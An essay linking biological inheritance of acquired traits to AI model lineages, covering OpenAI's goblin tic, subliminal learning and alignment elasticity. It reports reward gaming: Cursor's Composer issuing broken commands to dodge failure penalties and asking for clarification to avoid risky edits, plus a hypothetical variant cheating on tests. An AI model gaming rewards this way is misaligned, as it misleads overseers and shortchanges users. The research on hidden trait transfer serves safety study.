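Mammals have strong defences against this kind of inheritance. The historian of science Laurent Loison explains in Nahas's *Was Lamarck Right?* that mammals erase most methylation twice, once when they make eggs and sperm and again at the start of embryonic development. An embryo has to produce every type of cell, and it could not do so if its DNA kept the methylation pattern of an adult tissue. The erasure is imperfect, so a few marks survive.

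Small RNAs are another route from body to germline. Male rodents on a high-fat diet can pass metabolic problems to offspring that eat normally, and Danchin and colleagues report that RNAs in the sperm carry the effect. The sperm probably pick up these RNAs in the epididymis, a coiled tube they pass through after leaving the testis. The RNAs would then be moving from soma to germline, somewhat like Darwin's gemmules.

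The most direct tests transfer only the RNA. In one, described in *Improving the odds of survival* (Spanou, Andriopoulou and colleagues, 2025), researchers infected male mice with the parasite *Toxoplasma*, extracted small RNAs from their sperm and injected them into fertilised eggs. The resulting mice showed some of the same behavioural changes as the infected males' own offspring. Since the injected eggs had no infected father, the RNA must have caused at least part of the effect.

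Spanou and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers added methylation to two metabolic genes in mouse stem cells and grew mice from them. The mice became obese or developed high cholesterol, and they passed on both the condition and the methylation for at least four generations. The experiment shows that methylation can persist through a mammal's germline, but because the researchers added it themselves, it does not show that a mouse could acquire such a mark during its life. Spanou and colleagues also want independent replications.

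Human evidence is harder to interpret. Nahas reports that the children of women who were pregnant during famines in the Netherlands and China had more diabetes and kidney disease, and that the grandchildren were also affected. But a famine during pregnancy directly exposes the mother, the fetus, and the fetal germ cells that later produce the grandchildren. The great-grandchildren are the first generation not directly exposed, so only an effect in them would have to be inherited.

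Parents can also pass a trait to their offspring through behaviour, without the germline playing any part. Danchin and colleagues describe female rats that receive little care as pups and then neglect their own. The neglect alters the methylation of genes in a pup's brain, which affects how she later treats her young, and they develop the same alteration. Wren 2 could acquire Wren 1's apologies in much the same way, by training on its answers.

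### How long the effects last and whether they help

| Inherited change | How long it lasts | Whether it helps descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Body mutations in plants and corals | Indefinitely, unless selection or chance removes them | Rarely, because they are random |
| CRISPR fragments | While the virus is still around | Yes, against that virus |
| Methylation differences in thale cress | At least eight generations | Unclear |
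| Worms' avoidance of PA14 | Two generations in an independent test, four in the original | Probably, if PA14 is still around |
| Extra smell-detecting cells in mice | One generation | Unclear |
| Metabolic problems from a father's diet | At least one generation | No |
| Edited methylation in mice | At least four generations | No |

Most inherited effects in animals fade within a few generations, but some in worms last much longer. Danchin and colleagues list cases of 14, 25 and 80 generations, which involve small RNAs that silence particular genes. The evidence that acquired behaviour is inherited is weaker.

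The best evidence that inheritance helps comes from worms. According to *Nongenetic inheritance and multigenerational plasticity in the nematode C. elegans*, descendants that inherit avoidance of the pathogen PA14 survive better when they meet it. Only about 5 per cent of the mothers died in training, so the experiment probably did not just select worms that already avoided PA14.

The same mechanism can also harm the worms, because the RNA that Sengupta and colleagues studied makes them avoid a beneficial bacterium as well as the harmful one. *Inheritance of Stress Responses via Small Non-Coding RNAs in Invertebrates and Mammals* cites experiments in which offspring avoided PA14 if their mothers had spent eight hours on it, but liked it more than usual if their mothers had spent four. *Intergenerational adaptations to stress are evolutionarily conserved, stress-specific, and have deleterious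 trade-offs* reports that preparing offspring for one kind of stress can leave them worse off in other ways. Nahas notes that exposing one generation of water fleas to a bacterial pathogen reduced the fitness of later ones.

Fading may therefore be an advantage, since a warning about a pathogen is no longer useful once the pathogen leaves. Danchin and colleagues hypothesize that a fading change could still have permanent consequences. If conditions stay the same for long enough, epigenetic marks might persist and make mutations more likely at the places they mark, and selection could then fix the trait in the DNA. This resembles the Baldwin effect in some ways, in which learning allows time for genetic change.

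### Why separate germlines may have evolved

Biologists have proposed several reasons why so many animals largely prevent the inheritance of acquired traits, even though it may sometimes be useful. Under the main explanations, the barrier is mostly a side effect rather than a way to keep out harmful acquired traits.

Leo Buss argued in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987) that the cells in a body can compete with one another. A mutant cell that is more likely to produce eggs or sperm, and less likely to do its share of the body's work, will leave more descendants than its neighbours even if the animal suffers. Setting the germline aside early prevents this, because a cell outside it that mutates later can no longer contribute to the next generation. Such competition occurs in the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, where germ cells from one colony sometimes take over the reproduction of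 another after the two fuse. Plants face less danger because rigid walls hold their cells in place, which may be why they manage without an early germline.

This reason applies only where parts reproduce and compete, and the parts of a language model do not. No weight in Wren 1 can multiply and crowd out the others. Whole models could compete if a company made many fine-tuned variants and built the next release from whichever scored best. A variant that had learned to cheat on the tests would then resemble a selfish cell, and building the next release from a stored base model instead would keep that variant from founding a lineage.

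Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and the chemistry that keeps a body running can damage it. An animal can reduce both problems in its germ cells if those cells divide less and are less metabolically active, while other cells carry out the body's functions. Milholland and colleagues found in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* (2017) that body cells mutate far faster than germ cells in both species. This shows that germ cells are better protected, but it doesn't show that they became separate for that reason.

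A computer experiment supports the idea more directly. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby and colleagues evolved groups of self-copying programs that had to perform useful tasks, where performing the tasks caused mutations. Some groups evolved a division of labour in which certain members did most of the harmful work while the rest reproduced.

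Answering customers does not damage Wren 1 in this way, because its weights change only in training. So this reason for having a germline applies to AI only if repeated training does comparable damage.

**Healthy mitochondria.** Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its energy, have their own DNA. A cell contains many copies and shares them out more or less at random when it divides, so after many divisions some cells have mostly good copies and others mostly bad ones. Radzvilavicius and colleagues modelled the consequences in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (2016). In their model, if mitochondrial DNA mutates slowly, as in plants and corals, organisms do better to make eggs and sperm late, from body cells, because by then the cells differ in quality and selection can remove the bad ones. If it mutates quickly, as in most active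 animals, the extra divisions add too many errors, and organisms do better to set egg cells aside early. The theory explains why some organisms have no early germline, but AI models contain nothing like mitochondria, so it gives no reason to expect or want a germline in them.

In 1977 Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory, which starts from the fact that repairing the body takes energy an animal could use to reproduce. A wild mouse will probably be eaten within a year or two, so the energy needed to maintain a body that could last fifty years would be wasted. The germline has to stay in good condition indefinitely, but the body needs to last only as long as it is likely to be useful. The theory explains ageing better than it explains how germlines began, because it assumes that body and germline are already separate.

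Part of this reasoning applies to AI models. A company can specialise Wren 1 heavily for accounting, compress it to run cheaply and delete it when it is out of date, as long as Wren Base is safe. The trade-off does not apply, because a stored file needs hardly any repair and keeping it costs little compared with training a new model.

These theories leave out the most obvious reason for a germline in AI, which is that returning to the base model discards whatever the last model learned that its developer did not want. It also discards whatever was worth keeping, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of each the model learned and on how fast the model's circumstances change.

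### What remains of Weismann's rule

*The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context* argues that biology has no strict laws, since almost every rule has exceptions, and so objects to some popular accounts that present the worm experiments as the overthrow of one. Most animals still separate germline and soma early, even though RNA can cross the barrier in worms. Loison similarly told Nahas that epigenetics mostly does not vindicate Lamarck. Nineteenth-century naturalists thought heredity normally worked through the inheritance of acquired traits, whereas the modern examples are weak and occasional.

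In *Weismann Rules! OK?* (2007), the evolutionary biologist David Haig defends Weismann by arguing that Weismann's distinction between germ-plasm and soma was closer to our distinction between genotype and phenotype than to the one between germ cells and body cells. On this reading, a molecule that travels from the gut to an egg does not refute Weismann, because his claim was that a change in the body could not produce the matching change in the hereditary material. Haig accepts that epigenetic inheritance exists, but sees it as a tool of the genes and argues that natural selection, acting on random variation, produced it and made its effects useful.

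The worms fit this account well. They can pass on avoidance of PA14 because they already have elaborate machinery for handling small RNAs, but they cannot pass on their learned avoidance of *Serratia*. A general Lamarckian mechanism would not be so selective. CRISPR is selective too, since it can record exposure to a virus but not to a drought.

Haig's argument, though, is about where adaptation ultimately comes from, not about what a mechanism does once it exists. A bacterium with CRISPR acquires a specific, useful and heritable change from its surroundings, however CRISPR itself arose. Koonin and Wolf can therefore be right to call the process Lamarckian, and Haig can be right that it poses no threat to Darwin's theory.

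These exceptions show that inheriting acquired traits does not by itself make AI lineages unlike living things, since plenty of organisms do it to some extent. But fine-tuning one model from another still differs from the known biological channels, which are narrow. They carry a fragment of a virus, or a change in the activity of some genes, and in animals the effect usually fades. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model in response to almost any kind of example, and the next model starts with all of those adjustments at full strength. A mouse embryo erases most of its parents' methylation before it develops, but Wren 2 has no equivalent step unless the company goes back to Wren Base.

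## Whether acquired traits reach the next AI model

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell whether a new model inherited a habit from its predecessor or learned it independently. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but there was a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

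ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including Nerdy, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about science. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, and had unintentionally rewarded mentions of creatures as well. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to give answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than answers to the same problems without those words.

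OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. This was not yet inheritance, because the habit had spread from one setting to another within a single model.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, showed the stronger sign of inheritance. OpenAI had retired Nerdy in March and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet the new model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. OpenAI searched the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the two words. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

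OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The developer reuses some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on the examples makes the model still more likely to use the word.

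The first three steps happen inside one model. The habit can pass to another model at the fourth step, if the developer fine-tunes a successor on the answers. This data route is a likely explanation, given the examples in GPT-5.5's training data. It would work even if OpenAI had started GPT-5.5 from a base model that had never mentioned goblins. The goblins are a real counterpart to Wren 1's apologies, a useless tic that may have reached a successor through reused answers.

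At least two other explanations are possible, though. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have taught it the habit from scratch. Or OpenAI may have built GPT-5.5 from weights that already had the habit. OpenAI's account does not identify the starting checkpoint or report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples for comparison. The case is therefore good evidence that the habit could have passed through training data, but it does not show how much of the habit did. It provides almost no evidence about whether the habit passed through the weights.

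OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding app. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and bring back the goblin references. The instruction does not change the weights, so a model built from GPT-5.5's weights would probably start with the same tendency.

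### How often fine-tuned models become parents

Evidence about the weight route is easier to find among public models, because developers who share a model on Hugging Face can record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

They found 191,072 links between a model and another fine-tuned from it, 40,922 chains of three models, and 10,965 chains of four. They left merged models out of this count, so each model has at most one parent, and each chain of a given length ends in a different model. About 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models therefore had a parent that was itself fine-tuned, and about 6 per cent also had a fine-tuned grandparent.

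The true share is probably higher. If a company publishes an assistant without recording its base model, the assistant looks like the founder of a family. A model fine-tuned from that assistant starts with all of the company's post-training but isn't counted as having a fine-tuned parent.

Long chains exist but are unusual. Some models are nearly 40 generations from the start of their family, if one also counts merges and other kinds of derivation, such as compression. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measures downloads instead of counting models and finds much the same pattern, with 7 per cent of Hugging Face downloads going to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Sequential fine-tuning is therefore common among people who share models, though most start from something closer to the base. Neither result shows what the large laboratories do with models they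 keep private.

Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. They compared descriptive labels, such as licences and languages, so this is not evidence about inherited behaviour, but it does show how siblings can share a trait their parent lacked. For instance, about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because their makers used the same software.

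### What survives further training

Further training might remove some of what a model inherits through its weights.

Some traces of training clearly survive. A model becomes better at predicting the examples it trains on, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned from it inherits this advantage. This effect can help reconstruct family trees without access to the models' weights. If the accounting company trained Wren 2 from Wren 1, Wren 2 should predict Wren 1's training examples unusually well, even if the company never trained Wren 2 on them. That would show that Wren 2 came from Wren 1, but not whether Wren 2 still apologised.

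Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that acquired behaviour is fragile because models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiffer spring less, and in their theory a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring:

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for each dataset

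Suppose a developer pretrained a model on a thousand times as much text as it used for safety training. Under Ji and colleagues' theory, a little further training on something else would disturb the safety training about a thousand times as much as it would disturb the pretraining. The theory rests on assumptions about how the data are distributed, and the researchers acknowledge that these assumptions need more testing.

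In one of two tests of the idea, they saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a model, then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier checkpoint was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as an error of 0.1719 when imitating an earlier checkpoint and 0.1721 when imitating a later one.

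In the other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but got worse faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

This is decent evidence that a small amount of contrary training can undo a trait acquired in post-training. It is weaker evidence that such traits fade by themselves in a lineage, because the experiment deliberately trained the models to do the opposite. The accounting company might train Wren 2 on new tax forms, which would do little to stop it apologising.

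In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) explain the rebound differently. They theorise that its strength depends on the model's current behaviour and on how narrow the model's range of answers has become, and that it can undo bad behaviour as well as good. They also found that reversion can be incomplete. Models that had learned to behave safely, and then lost the behaviour through other training, relearned it much faster than they had first learned it. The same happened with other traits, including a positive or negative tone. A successor could therefore inherit a readiness to apologise even if it never apologises in a test.

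In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked inside small models to see how behaviour can change while knowledge remains. They pretrained the models on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon almost never used the other rules, but could still interpret text that contained them. The models lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer, as small random changes accumulated in the weights.

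The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving the learning rate should roughly double the time a model takes to stop using a rule, but roughly quadruple the time it takes to lose the ability to interpret that rule. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation.

The forgotten rules in this experiment came from pretraining, so the experiment does not show that traits from fine-tuning last as long. It fits Ji and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning often covers up what a base model learned without removing it, as do the results in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, each separately on both models' sets of example answers, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging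 a treatment differently when told its survival rate instead of its death rate. The resulting models' patterns of bias depended more on their base model than on their fine-tuning examples.

If traits in the base model are the most durable, an acquired trait may last longest when a developer builds it into the next base model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added extra text about well-behaved AI to one model's pretraining data. After identical post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a model trained on the ordinary data. A model given extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the models did not simply take on the behaviour they had read about.

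### Traits in data that never mentions them

The creature words were visible in GPT-5.5's training examples, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for testing subliminal learning. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

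Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes how it chooses numbers. When a copy of the same model is trained on those numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, so it acquires the preference too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers would change its weights in other ways, which need not have anything to do with cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

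Later experiments mostly support the importance of a shared base, but show that it isn't strictly necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's numbers and concluded that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo ran many more tests on small Pythia models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

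| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before fine-tuning | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

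Traits did transfer between models without a shared starting point, but the effects were usually very small. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language.

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when Tang and colleagues used a richer form of distillation. They had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word or word fragment. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested at larger sizes and across families. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training, so the reassuring results from lists of numbers may not apply to their models.

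Researchers also dispute how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of adapters because it peaked at certain ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Wolves appeared in 9 per cent of one student's answers before training, 50 per cent after training with a rank-32 adapter, and only 10 per cent with a rank-512 adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a developer places before a conversation. When they removed the prompt used in training, the rank-32 student's rate fell to 13 per cent. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so adapters are not essential, but the effect is sensitive to how the developer trains and tests the student.

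Subliminal learning complicates the case for the frozen base as a germline. It happens most easily between models that share a starting point, as assistants derived from the same base do. Training the next assistant on one assistant's outputs could therefore pass on traits that nobody can see in the data.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a Qwen assistant to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original assistant on the answers that contained only numbers and punctuation, and repeated this for ten generations. No generation inherited its predecessor's fine-tuned weights, and only the first teacher was fine-tuned on text about owls.

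The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The next generation did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original assistant never mentioned them in 300 attempts. After the initial drop, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation. A real lineage might lose the trait sooner, since Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers partly because the teachers' outputs passed the filter unusually often. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so almost none of its data passed the filter and the trait died out.

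Without the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their internal activity still differed from the original assistant's in the direction associated with the preference. Adding the difference found in one of these models to the original assistant's internal activity made the original mention owls, even with no system prompt. As in the relearning experiments, a trait may remain in a model after it stops appearing in the model's behavior.

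A model can also influence its successor by grading it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of invented words or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal scored. Although the student never saw anything the judge wrote, its preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment, usually too little to change its answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also found that judges which favoured undesirable behaviour, such as rudeness, could affect the student's answers.

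Subliminal learning isn't needed to explain the goblin habit, because the reward favoured creature words and the training examples contained them. For most traits, ordinary imitation is probably a much stronger route to the next model than subliminal learning, which matters mainly when a developer filters the data. Removing every answer that mentions a goblin should greatly reduce the habit, but the remaining answers could still carry a trace of it.

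### Learning from users every few hours

Most developers leave a model's weights fixed after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, instead keeps training its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, tests the result for faults and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so people may use several versions in a day. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that suggests code as people type. It reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version of Tab and collect the data for the next.

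In comparisons between versions of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies after this training. The gains are modest, but they come from real use, and the next version starts with them. This inheritance is closer to Lamarck's scheme than anything in the goblin case. When the change helps users, it also comes close to meeting Koonin and Wolf's stricter test.

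Composer also acquired habits that earned it rewards without helping anyone. Composer uses tools by issuing commands, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing broken commands when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users for clarification instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. If it hadn't, each new version would have started with these habits and then practised them on more users.

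Cursor's account shows inheritance from one checkpoint to the next, if each checkpoint counts as a generation. In that account, Cursor does not say whether the next major version of Composer starts from these weights or from a new base.

### Measuring what each route contributes

A developer could separate the routes by changing one at a time. Itzhak and colleagues combined each base model with each set of examples and repeated the training with different random choices. The accounting company could measure inheritance by doing the same with the starting weights and the data.

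It would first need a control model, made from Wren Base in the same way as Wren 1 but without the examples that taught Wren 1 to apologise. It would then have both models answer the same questions, and train four versions of Wren 2. The results might look like this, using invented figures:

| Starting weights | Who wrote the training answers | Wren 2's answers that include an apology |
|---|---|---|
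| Wren Base | Control model | 2% |
| Wren 1 | Control model | 30% |
| Wren Base | Wren 1 | 20% |
| Wren 1 | Wren 1 | 35% |

Here the weights alone would add 28 percentage points and the data alone would add 18. Using both would add 33, less than the sum of the two (46), because their contributions partly overlap. A single percentage for "inheritance" would hide that overlap.

The control model matters because deleting Wren 1's apologies from the data would not remove a subliminal signal. The company would also have to use the same rewards throughout and check that they didn't favour apologies. Otherwise all four versions might learn to apologise from scratch, a possibility that OpenAI's account does not rule out for GPT-5.5.

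Testing for learning from deployment requires another comparison. The company could train half of the models on customers' conversations that contain the printing fix, and the other half on matched conversations without it. That would double the number of combinations to eight. Running each one three times would take 24 training runs, which is affordable for a small model but not for a leading one.

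Counting apologies would miss traits that a model has but doesn't show. The company should also test each version with and without its usual system prompt, and measure how quickly it learns to apologise when given a few examples. If a version that starts from Wren 1 never apologises but learns the habit much faster than one that starts from Wren Base, it has inherited something. The company would need to repeat the experiment with a useful skill and a safety behaviour, since these may not survive further training as well as a verbal tic does.

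OpenAI could investigate GPT-5.5's goblin habit with less effort by testing the checkpoint from which its post-training began. It could give that checkpoint and an older base model the same passages to continue, then compare how strongly each favoured creature words. If the checkpoint favoured them no more than the older model did, the habit must have come from GPT-5.5's own post-training, and repeating that training with the creature examples replaced would show how much they contributed. If the checkpoint already favoured creature words more strongly, OpenAI would have to examine the weights it was built from and the text it was trained on.

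## When inheriting acquired traits speeds adaptation and when it slows it

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve quickly partly because a lineage can keep what it has learned, but it can keep bad habits just as easily. Theorists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1990s, using mathematical models to compare how well populations with different rules of inheritance adapt to changing conditions. Inheriting acquired traits helps in many of these models and hurts in some, depending mostly on how well the parents' conditions predict their descendants' and whether what the parents learned was right.

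### How far a lineage is from its best behaviour

Lo and Zhao model a simple organism in which each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation. Everyone who chose it has m offspring, and everyone else has none. A desert plant would fit this model if its seeds sprouted in either autumn or spring, and autumn seedlings survived only in wet years and spring seedlings only in dry ones.

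A lineage inherits a behaviour, the proportion f of its seeds that sprout in autumn. The lineage multiplies by mf in a wet year and by m(1 − f) in a dry one. If every seed sprouts in autumn, the lineage does extremely well until the first dry year, when it dies out. Because growth multiplies from year to year, long-run success depends on the average logarithm of the yearly growth factors, which is highest when f equals p, the probability of a wet year. If 60 per cent of years are wet, 60 per cent of the seeds should sprout in autumn.

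Lo and Zhao call the growth a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the probabilities of wet and dry years with the proportions of seeds whose timing suits each. It is zero when they match. If 60 per cent of years are wet but only 40 per cent of seeds sprout in autumn, the regret is 0.6 log(1.5) + 0.4 log(0.667), or about 0.081 using natural logarithms. A perfectly adapted lineage would grow about 8 per cent faster per generation. When the proportions nearly match, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

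Lo and Zhao apply this to AI by treating regret as the gap between a system's performance and the best possible performance, and a generation as one cycle of improvement. Wren's regret would be what its customers lose because it is not the best accounting assistant it could be. This is an analogy, and a real model's performance may not follow the same formula.

### Selection, inherited learning and search

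In Lo and Zhao's main example, the climate changes permanently and the best behaviour moves from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and the others still behave as before. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations the population needed to reduce its regret to 1 per cent of the starting level.

Under selection alone, which they call Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only because the adapted lineage outgrows the other. Its advantage, Δ, is the 0.081 calculated above, so the two lineages become equally common after about log(10,000)/0.081 = 114 generations. For most of that time the population behaves almost as badly as it did at the start. It reaches the target after about 145 generations.

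Under Lamarckian evolution, the unadapted lineage also learns, and its descendants inherit the result:

f(t+1) = f(t) + λ(p_new − f(t))

Here p_new is the new best behaviour and λ is the share of the remaining gap that the lineage closes in each generation. With λ at 0.10, the behaviour moves from 0.40 to 0.42, then 0.438, then about 0.454. λ reflects both learning and transmission, so individuals that learned a fifth of what they needed and passed on half of it would also have a λ of 0.10.

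After 22 generations, the gap is about a tenth of its original size. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it has fallen to about a hundredth of its original value, and the population has reached the target.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations to reach 1% of initial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
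| Inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Inherited learning and search, with one variant | The learning rate plus a term for search | 0.824 | 6.2 |

The first two rates are not very different. Most of the gap between 145 generations and 22 comes from the rarity of the adapted lineage. Selection can only spread a behaviour that somebody already has, and each tenfold reduction in the adapted lineage's initial share adds about 28 generations. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so if nobody has the behaviour, selection can never produce it. Learners improve their own behaviour instead of waiting for a rare lineage to replace them, so they can adapt even if nobody had the right behaviour to begin with.

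Learning has the higher long-run rate if −2 log(1 − λ) is greater than 2Δ, or equivalently, if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example, the threshold is about 0.078, so a λ of 0.10 is high enough.

When learning is much weaker than this, inheriting it can slow adaptation even though every learned change is an improvement. At a λ of 0.01, the population takes 223 generations to reach the target, compared with 145 under selection alone. The learners improve just enough to avoid being replaced by the adapted lineage, which loses its advantage and stops spreading as their behaviour gets closer to its own. The population then can't reach the target until the learners get there by learning. Baldwin thought learning helped evolution by keeping animals alive until better inborn variants appeared, but here the better variant already exists and learning helps its competitors survive.

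The slow learners are behind only near the end, though. By the same formula, a λ of 0.01 would remove the first 90 per cent of the regret in about 115 generations, while selection takes 125. The condition on λ concerns the long run, so learners that fail it can still reach a target sooner than selection does. A λ of 0.02 fails the condition, but would reach the 1 per cent target in about 115 generations because the learners avoid the long wait for a rare lineage to spread.

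Lo and Zhao add a search step and call the result agent-directed evolution. In each generation, the agent produces variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the best, and the agent then learns as before. In the example, each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. One variant per generation cuts the time from 22 generations to 6.2, and ten variants cut it to 3.9.

The first of those reductions has little to do with search, because an agent with only one variant has nothing to choose between. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, and this one closes a quarter of the gap on average, so it acts as a second, stronger round of learning. Only the reduction from 6.2 to 3.9 comes from choosing among variants. Each additional variant helps, but by less than the one before, so if producing variants uses resources, the agent should stop at some point.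 If each variant took 5 per cent of the resources of a round of learning, five variants would use the least in total in this example.

All of these results depend on learning that moves towards the right target, since p_new is written into the learning rule. The lessons also contain no noise, the environment changes only once, and the population is large enough to ignore random drift. These conditions strongly favour inheriting what one's parents learned. Useless habits such as Wren 1's apologies could not arise in this version of the model.

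### Learning towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao drop the most important of these assumptions in a second version. The evaluator now favours a behaviour other than the best one, and both search and learning move towards it. The learners approach this wrong target exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one. Their scores from the evaluator improve steadily, but their true regret stops falling at a level set by the evaluator's error. Adding variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

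The population as a whole still recovers, because the original adapted lineage is still there. Selection depends on how many offspring individuals actually have, which the evaluator does not influence, so the adapted lineage keeps growing faster and eventually takes over. The smaller the evaluator's error, the longer this takes. Lo and Zhao's formulas give the following rough figures for the example in which the best behaviour is 0.60 and one individual in 10,000 starts with it:

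| Where the other lineage's behaviour ends up | Its lasting regret | Generations until the adapted lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.192 | About 50 |
| 0.40 (no learning) | 0.081 | About 114 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | About 450 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | About 1,800 |

A slightly wrong evaluator is still very useful. Learners that aim at 0.55 quickly remove about 94 per cent of their regret, which is much better than waiting more than a hundred generations for selection. The remaining error is small but extremely persistent. Learners that aim at 0.30 end up worse than they started, and selection quickly replaces them.

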